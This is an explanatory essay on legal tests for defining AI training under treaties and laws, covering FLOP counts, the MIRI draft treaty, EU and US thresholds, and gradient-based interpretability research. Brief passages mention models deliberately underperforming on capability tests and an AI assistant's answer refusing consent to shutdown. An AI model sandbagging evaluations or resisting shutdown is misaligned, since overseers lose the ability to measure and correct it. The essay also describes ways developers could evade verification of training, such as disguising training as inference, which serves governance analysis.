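# Legal tests for AI training: backward passes, optimizer state, persistence, loss reduction and capability gain

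## What is AI training, and why would a treaty need a legal test for it?

Training is the process that gives a neural network its abilities. A neural network computes its outputs through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights or parameters, determine how it responds to any input. A developer starts with random weights and runs a procedure that adjusts them thousands or millions of times, until the outputs are good. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Inference means running a trained network to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies.

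Some proposals for international agreements on AI would limit training and permit inference. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. It sets out a treaty led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above a certain size but let people keep using existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, divides such agreements into rules that define the commitment, institutions that enforce it, and technical mechanisms that verify it. A legal test for training belongs to the rules, but the institutions and mechanisms also depend on it, because inspectors have to know what they are looking for. The same chips can do both training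 and inference, and much of the arithmetic is identical, so finding a data centre running at full power does not by itself show a breach.

### One training step

Training repeats four steps many times: a forward pass, a loss calculation, a backward pass and an optimizer update. A model with two weights is enough to show all four. The model multiplies its input by a first weight, w₁, to get an intermediate value, h, then multiplies h by a second weight, w₂, to get its output. Suppose w₁ is 1, w₂ is 3, and in one training example the input 2 should give the output 10.

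The forward pass runs the model from input to output. Here h = 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is 3 × 2 = 6.

The loss is a number that measures how bad that output is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (6 − 10)² = 16.

The backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the model, calculating a slope for each number, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. The slope for the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, so the loss falls as the output rises. The output is w₂ times h, so the slope for w₂ is −8 × 2 = −16 and the slope for h is −8 × 3 = −24. One stage further back, h is w₁ times the input, so the slope for w₁ is −24 × 2 = −48. The slopes for the two weights, −48 and −16, make up the gradient. The slope for w₁ can be checked by raising w₁ from 1 to 1.01. The output becomes 6.06 and the loss falls by about 0.48 to 15.52, which matches the expected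 change of −48 × 0.01.

So far nothing about the model has changed. The weights are still 1 and 3, and if the developer threw the gradient away the model would behave exactly as before. The change comes with the optimizer update. The simplest optimizer multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ moves from 1 to 1.48 and w₂ from 3 to 3.16. A new forward pass on the same input now gives 9.35, and the loss has dropped from 16 to about 0.42. (Practical optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, known as optimizer state, to steady the updates.)

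Computing a gradient and changing a weight are therefore separate events, and a lawyer could attach a definition of training to either of them.

Inference uses only the forward pass. A user supplies the input 2 and the model returns 6. There is no correct answer to compare the output with, so there is no loss, gradient or weight update. A language model does the same thing with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs the forward pass again. The weights don't change, even over a reply of a thousand tokens.

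### What a step costs

Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, so running a model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP per token.

The full backward pass takes about 4N FLOP per token, twice as much as the forward pass, and the toy model shows why. At w₂, the forward pass did one multiplication and the backward pass did two. One gave the slope of w₂, which is needed for the update, and the other gave the slope of h, which is needed to continue back to w₁. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives the same split for a layer with n weights: 2n FLOP for the forward pass, 2n for the gradients of the layer's inputs and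 2n for the gradients of its weights. The two passes together take about 6N FLOP per token, so a run over D tokens takes about 6ND. Training a dense model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The optimizer update is the only part of training that changes the model, yet it accounts for very little of this total. It takes a handful of operations per weight, once per step, whereas the forward and backward passes take six million operations per weight in a step that covers a million tokens.

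The rule is an approximation. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a fuller count that includes attention, the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. To save memory, developers also often discard intermediate values such as h and compute them again for the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as an additional forward pass, which brings the total to about 8N per token, so one company could report a third more compute than another for training an identical model.

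A larger difficulty for a treaty is that the operation count alone cannot distinguish training from use. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP, which a dense model with 10 billion weights would reach after about 17 trillion tokens. Generating about 50 trillion tokens with the same model would take the same amount of arithmetic, but the draft would allow it. Someone therefore has to decide which operations count as training before anyone can add them up.

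### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers train large language models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model usually learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text.

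Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest. RL suits mathematics and programming especially well because, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a computer can check the answers automatically. RL involves a good deal of inference, since the model must generate attempts before they can be graded, and the arithmetic in that part of the run looks the same as in ordinary use.

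People in the field disagree about which stage matters more. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. There is evidence that those techniques can add a great deal of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from RL. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The acceleration came in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to RL and to models that reason at length, but other things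 also changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused it. The dispute would matter a lot for a treaty that limited only pretraining, but it matters less otherwise, because both stages change weights.

### Why limit training and leave use alone?

The main reason for regulating training is what *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the current regulatory assumption that training is the primary source of dangerous capabilities. Inference uses capabilities a model already has. On this view, if no one trains a stronger model, the most advanced capabilities stay roughly where they are, however many people use existing models.

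Training is also easier to detect than the use of finished models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying rules on training, observes that large runs have used hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, joined by fast links, for weeks or months. Such facilities are hard to conceal. Once a model is trained, anyone who has the weights can copy them without detection and run them on consumer hardware, because running a model needs much less communication between chips. To control models at that point, a government would have to police what people do on their own computers. Shavit rejects this on ethical grounds and proposes controlling how developers create models instead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty similarly favours working through hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but only a few companies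 can make the chips.

Even in a monitored data centre, inference is harder for inspectors to check than training. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. Checking an existing AI requires some judgement about what it is working on, and so some access to what its users ask of it.

A treaty that leaves inference alone also lets companies keep earning money from the models they have, and lets everyone else keep using them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts and writes policy proposals on advanced AI, suggests an extreme version as a stopgap. A government could require AI companies to spend all of their computing power on inference for outside customers, which would keep revenue coming in but leave no computing power for training. Dean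 and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate a milder version, in which research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

The weak point here is the premise that existing models are safe to use. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or automate much of AI development, a treaty would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. They thought that no model as of August 2025 was obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement is now harder to rely on. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms is possible as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. One option from the AI Futures Project would restrict inference by allowing only models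 trained at least nine months earlier to assist in AI research. A treaty that limited only training would still forbid the next big run, but it would not stop people from using existing models to find ways to make that run smaller, which is why the MIRI draft adds separate restrictions on research.

### The weight-change rule

The simplest legal test defines training as any process that optimizes a model's weights. The MIRI draft uses this kind of definition.

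The rule is appealing because it is simple. It covers pretraining, RL and any future method that works by improving weights. Applying it doesn't require measuring what the model can do or having a theory of what makes a model dangerous. Weights are also just numbers in a file, so in principle an inspector could compare Monday's file with Friday's.

The rule can cover too much. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a training method meant to make language models invent fewer facts. This counts as training because it optimizes weights, but most people would want such work to continue under a treaty about superintelligence, even though a model that invents fewer facts is arguably also somewhat more capable. Read literally, the rule also covers the two-weight model above. Drafters deal with this by adding size thresholds and exemptions. Scher and colleagues leave runs below 10²²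 FLOP (about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips) alone and let a technical body authorise larger ones for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

It can also cover too little. Without changing a model's weights, a company may get solutions the model could not otherwise have reached by letting it write out ten times as much reasoning before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw this as a general problem for the laws then in preparation in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. Those laws largely assumed that progress came from scaling up pretraining, while the major companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* goes further and suggests that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance.

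### Fidelity, resistance to gaming and observability

Whether another test would be better than this one depends on what the test needs to do. One criterion is fidelity, or how closely a test matches the activity that creates the risk. This test lacks fidelity for both the reasoning model and the hallucination method, because it is too narrow in one case and too broad in the other.

A test's resistance to gaming is how hard it is to continue the risky activity without meeting the test's definition of training. Shavit assumes an opponent that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply, and that may have help from a government's hackers. Some gaming needs no deception. For example, Lorica, citing Anthropic, notes that a treaty limiting pretraining would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

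Observability is whether an inspector could establish that the test is met, and what access that would require. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that states are much more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify, and that violations should be detected before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Some rules are easier to verify than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and new verification hardware.

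Improving a test on one of these criteria tends to weaken it on another. Fidelity and observability conflict because risk lies in what a model can do, while outsiders can most easily observe physical things. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. To tell them apart, an inspector has to examine the code and data, which are what developers most want to keep private. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base training limits on the capabilities of the resulting system, but no one can confidently predict those before the run, so they settled for counting operations.

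Basing a legal test on something easy to observe can also make the test easier to game. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, even when it is hidden in a workload declared as inference. If the law defined training by the power pattern of synchronous training, developers would have a strong reason to look for a way to train without producing that pattern.

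Wording a test broadly enough to stop evasion also makes it cover things it shouldn't. Scher and colleagues worry that banning only machine learning would push researchers towards new methods outside the definition, so they define AI broadly. They concede that their definition may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers.

The AI Futures Project finds the same trade-offs among its own options. Shares of computing power are quantitative and auditors can check them, but they are a poor proxy for danger. Capability scores are a better proxy, but a company could have its models deliberately underperform on tests. A direct limit on risk would fit the aim best, but it would depend on the subjective estimates of assessors whom the companies would be trying to persuade.

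## How do laws and treaty drafts define training now?

Existing laws and treaty drafts start from something like the weight-change rule and add to it. A legal text can identify training by its mechanism (what the computation does to the model), its purpose (what the developer is trying to achieve) or its effect (what the model can do afterwards). Drafters mix the three, sometimes within one definition. The choice matters because the same computation can count as training under one test and not under another. For example, running an existing model to produce training data for a new one would count as training under a purpose test but not under a mechanism test, because the computation itself is inference.

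### What the MIRI draft calls a training run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples are pretraining, fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning, large hyperparameter searches, self-play (learning by competing against copies of itself) and curriculum training (training on material in a set order, typically from easy to hard).

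The word "optimizes" is narrower than "changes". Developers often round a finished model's weights to fewer digits so it can run on cheaper hardware. This can change every weight, but it saves memory and makes the model slightly worse, so few people would call it optimizing the weights. Averaging the weights of two models is a harder case. The result may be better than either original, but simple averaging involves no search or learning, so on a strict reading it is not a training run. A run that goes wrong and leaves the model worse should presumably still count, since otherwise a developer could not know whether it was training until the run had finished. If so, "optimizes" refers to the aim of the procedure, and the seemingly mechanical definition includes a small test of purpose.

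The draft explains "parameters" broadly, as whatever specifies how information moves through the network. This would cover a developer who freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones attached to them. The draft mentions gradients but does not require them, because the words "or other search/learning methods" also cover any procedure that improves weights by trial and error, even one with no backward pass.

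Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate. A hyperparameter search usually trains a separate model with each of many settings, then keeps the best one. Scher and colleagues list large searches that update parameters as training runs, which implies that all the trials in a search count towards one total, even though the developer discards most of the models.

A separate definition, of "methods used to create frontier models", covers model designs, optimizers, data generation and training algorithms. It excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Because the definition tests for a mechanism, it misses any gains a company makes by letting a model reason for longer.

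Other parts of the draft use tests of effect and purpose. The article on research uses a test of effect because, according to MIRI's summary, it restricts training methods that would greatly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing power needed. Purpose matters when a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation. The parties must then presume that the developer aims to create superintelligence, so they do not have to prove its intent.

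### The draft's three limits

The draft exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP and bans those above 10²⁴. For runs in between, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility and may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if these show worrying capabilities.

A third limit, of 10²³ FLOP, applies to post-training, meaning any training run after a model's pretraining. Scher and colleagues say they intend it for existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. A government cannot stop people from using those models, but it can stop large modifications. The draft treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a company could not resume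 an old pretraining run and claim the higher limit.

For new models, the boundary is easier to move. The draft's definition of pretraining can include reinforcement learning done before any adaptation to a particular task or domain. A developer that moved its reinforcement learning into pretraining could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP for both together, whereas the same reinforcement learning done later would face the limit of 10²³. The limits also apply to each run separately, so a company could do two successive post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each without exceeding the limit, although inspectors would have to approve both and could refuse the second.

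The draft is stricter about how to count an operation. Chips do arithmetic faster with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer that switched to 8-bit arithmetic could not count each operation as half. One that used 32-bit arithmetic might have to count each as two, though the draft gives no conversion rates.

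MIRI has not announced any change to these definitions. Its May 2026 summary repeats the three limits and refers readers to the November 2025 report. An undated version, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run in the same words, but its definitions include no FLOP limits or approved list.

### Two ways of counting in the European Union

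The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, but it does not limit training. The size of the training run helps decide which duties apply. Training with more than 10²³ FLOP is a sign that a model that can generate language, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which bring further duties, though the company can contest this. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's summary.

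The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

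For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines apply the weight-change rule by counting compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For models that may carry systemic risk, they use a broader measure, cumulative training compute, which comes from *Recital 111* of the Act. Recitals are explanatory statements that precede an EU law's articles. This one includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which here means data a model produces to train itself or another model.

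The recital's test is one of purpose, but the Commission's is closer to one of effect. Its general rule is that companies should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The two tests give different results whenever an effort to improve the model fails. If a developer generates a large set of practice problems, finds them useless and deletes them, the recital's wording would include the compute because the developer intended to improve the model, but the Commission's rule would not because the model did not improve. The Commission adds that companies must in any case include compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the mechanism test remains as a minimum.

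The two notions can give very different totals. Suppose a company uses a model with 100 billion weights to write 10 trillion tokens of practice material. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then trains a model with 10 billion weights on the best tenth, or 1 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Only this second amount directly contributes to parameter updates, and it is below even the 10²³ mark for a general-purpose model. The cumulative total, which also includes writing the practice material, is about 34 times as large.

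Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem under the narrower notion, because the guidelines don't settle whether generating the model's attempts "directly" contributes to the updates. The cumulative notion avoids this problem, since the attempts plainly contribute to the model's capabilities.

### What the EU count includes and leaves out

The annex to the guidelines applies the cumulative notion to specific cases. Sorting them by mechanism, purpose and effect, which the Commission does not do, shows which test each case follows.

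| Compute spent on | Does the Commission count it? | Does it update weights that end up in the model? | Is it meant to improve the model? | Does it add to the model's capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | No | No | Often | Yes |
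| Training models whose weights the developer then merges | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Evaluations and other pure diagnostics | No | No | No | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | No | Yes | Only through what people learn |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Training reward models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | It helps calculate the updates | No | No |

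Despite the language about intentions and capabilities, the Commission's answers match the mechanism column most closely. They differ from it only by including private synthetic data and excluding recomputed activations, the two places where the annex puts effect ahead of mechanism.

On synthetic data, the Commission gives the example of a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The company must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. This keeps developers from evading the count by moving work from the training run into data preparation. However, the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This creates a loophole, because a company could reduce its total by publishing a dataset it generated for its own model, though its competitors would then have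 the same data.

Another weak point is the distinction between discarded samples, which count, and failed experiments in generating data, which don't. A developer could divide one large effort into many small ones and describe the unproductive ones as failures. An auditor would have to judge whether the efforts were separate.

The Commission's rule on merging covers weight averaging, which the MIRI draft may miss. Averaging takes very little arithmetic, but the Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights involved. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. The same rule applies when a developer starts training from existing weights.

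Other exclusions depend on how a computation improves the model. Exploratory research may have a very large effect, by leading to a far more efficient training method, but the Commission excludes it when it helps only "through lessons learnt by humans". This made sense when people designed and interpreted the experiments. If an AI system does that work and applies the lessons itself, the exclusion as worded no longer applies, and the general rule would seem to require the company to count the computation.

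Distillation trains a smaller student model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger parent. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the parent's private data for the student, but not the compute used to train the parent. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Both exclusions let a developer improve a model through another model whose training compute isn't counted. The exclusions cover only training, so the compute used to run a reward model while the main model learns would still appear to count.

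The Commission leaves out recomputed activations (the intermediate values that developers discard to save memory), so two companies that train identical models in different ways report the same total. The MIRI draft has no such rule, and its reference to total operations suggests that recomputation would count.

The Commission lets companies use any method of estimation, provided they believe it is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A company could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and still be within the margin. This may be tolerable in a law that determines who must file documents and assess risks, but a treaty that banned everything above a number would need a much tighter margin or a limit set lower to allow for the error.

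### When a modified model becomes a new responsibility

The guidelines treat fine-tuning much more leniently when another company does it. That company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is a test of effect, but the Commission uses compute as a proxy, with an indicative threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original model. The *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

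The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is far stricter. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A company modifying it could use about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reaching the Commission's threshold, but the draft treaty would stop it at 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. The Commission's rule is meant to settle who should document a changed model, while the MIRI draft is meant to prevent the change.

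The original developer gets no such allowance. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as development of the same model, even after release, and expects the developer to keep tracking its cumulative total. This goes beyond the recital, which refers to activities before deployment. It is also a better rule, because companies now keep improving models after release.

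### Did the 2026 amendments change any of this?

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems and strengthened enforcement, but did not change the count of training compute. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to the definition of a general-purpose model or to the compute threshold. The Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, which includes the amendments, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

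Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions about compute thresholds and modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes these answers as clarifying how the existing rules apply.

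### Definitions in the United States

American texts have mostly set a compute threshold without defining training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, described the models of concern partly by their capabilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the order used compute as a substitute for capability, requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold depended on the content of the training data, unlike the MIRI limits and the EU thresholds.

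California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This is 100 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, but crossing it triggers duties to publish and report rather than a prohibition. The statute counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by changing the type of arithmetic. It also adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer, which avoids the MIRI draft's problem with successive runs. But "material" could refer to the size of a modification or to its effect, and the statute has no rule on synthetic data. A company that shifted compute from training to generating data might therefore reduce its total under California's law while its cumulative total under the EU's rules stayed the same.

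New York's RAISE Act treated distillation differently. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million. A distilled model could therefore qualify however few operations its own training took. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

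## Does running a backward pass mean that a model is being trained?

Almost every large model today learns through backward passes, so a drafter might define training as any computation of gradients. The backward pass takes most of the computation in a training step, while the weight update is brief and could be done later or on another machine. A test based on gradients would still count such a run as training, even if the developer restored the old weights before an inspector arrived, and inspectors would not have to look at the weights.

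Computing a gradient does not by itself change a model's weights, as the two-weight model showed. Researchers and companies compute gradients for many purposes that don't involve updating the weights, and this test would count all of these uses as training. It would also miss any method that improves weights without a backward pass.

### Gradients that explain a model

Many of these purposes fall under attribution, working out what a model's output depends on. The most direct method is to change something and see what happens. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two similar prompts, such as a question about France and the same question about Italy. They copy one activation (an intermediate value, like h in the two-weight model) from the second run into the first and measure how much the output changes. Testing each activation takes a separate forward pass, and a large model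 has a great many activations.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers take a measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, and calculate its slope with respect to each activation. They multiply each slope by the difference between the activation's values in the two runs, then use the results to rank the model's parts by estimated effect.

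Suppose the second input to the two-weight model is 3, so that h is 3 instead of 2. The slope of the loss for h was −24, so attribution patching predicts that copying the new h into the first run would lower the loss by 24. But the output becomes 9 and the loss falls from 16 to 1, a drop of 15. The estimate is too large because the loss curve flattens as the output approaches 10. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the method's error to such curvature and corrects for it with one further calculation, which would remove the error in this example. In GPT-2, an early language model, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error.

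Integrated gradients accounts for curvature by averaging the slope at several points between a baseline and the actual value. In the example, the slope is −24 when h is 2 and −6 when h is 3, and their average, −15, is exactly right. Researchers often use the method on inputs, for instance to find which pixels led a model to label a picture as a dog. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied it to activations, averaging over ten points, which takes about ten backward passes instead of one.

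Influence functions trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the training passages that made models with up to 52 billion weights more likely to give a particular answer. They differentiated two things with respect to the weights: the log-probability of the answer, f, and the loss on each training passage, L. They then estimated

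influence ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L

where ∇f and ∇L are the two gradients, G is a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The result estimates how much more likely the answer would become if the passage were added to the training data. In one case the answer came from an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the human crew to stay. The calculation works out what an update would do, but nobody makes the update.

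### Gradients that change the input

Other methods do make updates, but to the input. In feature visualization, researchers start with an image of random noise and differentiate one neuron's activation with respect to the pixels. They adjust every pixel in the direction that raises the activation and repeat this until the image shows what the neuron responds to. The loop has a forward pass, an objective, a backward pass and often the same optimizer that developers use for training, but the optimizer changes the pixels and not the network's weights.

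Robustness testers also run backward passes when they look for inputs that make a model fail. They differentiate the loss with respect to the input and search for small changes to the input that raise the loss. This search doesn't change the model's weights, though a developer may later train the model to resist the inputs that the testers found.

Some image generators use gradients while serving customers. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it over many steps. In one form of guidance, a second network scores how well the unfinished picture matches the request. At each step, the software differentiates that score with respect to the picture and changes the picture to raise the score. Under the gradient test, the company would be training a model every time a customer requested an image, while a competitor whose generator used guidance without gradients, which is also common,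 would not be.

### Input gradients and weight gradients

Apart from influence functions, all of these methods need gradients only for inputs or activations. A drafter could use this distinction, because the two kinds of gradient are calculated separately. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W to get a result z. During the backward pass, the layer receives g, the slope of the loss with respect to z. *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on efficient training, gives the gradient for the input as Wᵀg and the gradient for the weights as gxᵀ (ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped). Each accounts for about half of the backward pass's 4N FLOP per token, so a study that needs only input gradients can save about 2N. A study of activations halfway up the network can stop the backward pass there, which uses even less compute.

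Engineers already compute the input gradient and the weight gradient separately. When a model is too large for one chip, each chip may hold a few layers, and chips often sit idle while they wait for one another. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that sends the input gradient to the layer below immediately, because that layer is waiting only for this result. The software computes the weight gradient later, when the chip would otherwise be idle. This raised training speed by up to 23% with similar memory use.

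By their operation counts, the split is slightly uneven. Part of the attention calculation compares tokens with one another without using any weights, so it adds operations only for input gradients. In a model that keeps 8,192 values per token and processes passages of 4,096 tokens, input gradients take about 17% more operations than weight gradients, which is close enough to equal for most legal purposes.

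The distinction between weight gradients and input gradients still does not separate training from other work. Computing influence functions requires the full weight gradient for every passage examined, but it does not train the model. A developer can also improve a model's performance on a task using input gradients alone, by adjusting a "soft prompt" through gradient descent. A soft prompt is a short string of artificial input values that the software places before every user's text.

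### How large are these studies?

For most research, a size threshold makes the problem much smaller. Take a study of a model with 70 billion weights over a billion tokens of text, and compare it with the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft. (For attribution patching, the study also needs a billion tokens of contrasting prompts.)

| Method | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
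| Input gradients, one backward pass | 4N | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.028% |
| Attribution patching | 6N | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.042% |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 40N | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.28% |
| Influence functions, scanning the text | 6N | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.042% |
| Ordinary training on the same text | 6N | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.042% |

Every total is also below 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training begins under the draft. Attribution patching would have to process about 24 billion tokens to reach that level. The influence scan takes as much arithmetic as training on the same text, so an inspector could not tell from an operation count which of the two had taken place.

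Influence functions are also the most likely to exceed a limit. Searching an entire pretraining corpus would be "as expensive as pretraining", according to Grosse and colleagues. For the 70-billion-weight model, a complete search would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the pretraining corpus had 15 trillion tokens, about six times the limit. Grosse and colleagues instead searched at least 10 million passages. If each passage had 512 tokens, like one they illustrate, that search would take roughly 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for their largest model. Guided image generation could also exceed a limit unless the rule defines where one run ends, because a service runs indefinitely and its total compute keeps growing.

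Recent interpretability studies are mostly small. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used one H200 chip for about 65 hours to trace circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Even at full speed, the chip would have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. *STRIDE* (2026), which traces behaviour to training data, tested models with up to 1.38 billion weights, trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Training the largest took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

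Interpretability researchers often use more compute to train their tools than to calculate gradients through the model they study. A transcoder is a small network that learns to imitate one part of a model in a form that is easier to interpret. The study that used 65 hours on circuits took 665 to 790 H200-hours to train transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s to train one for a model with a billion weights. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 H200s for a model with 8 billion weights. The MIRI draft would require those chips to be in a monitored facility, because it allows only 16 H100s' worth of chips elsewhere.

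The largest public project of this kind is Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying Google's open Gemma 3 models. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), the tools cover every layer of five models with up to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) says it trained over a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project. An earlier, smaller release used over 6 × 10²² FLOP, more than a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3. That is above the draft's monitoring threshold, but the compute was spread over more than 400 networks, so each would probably count as a separate small run.

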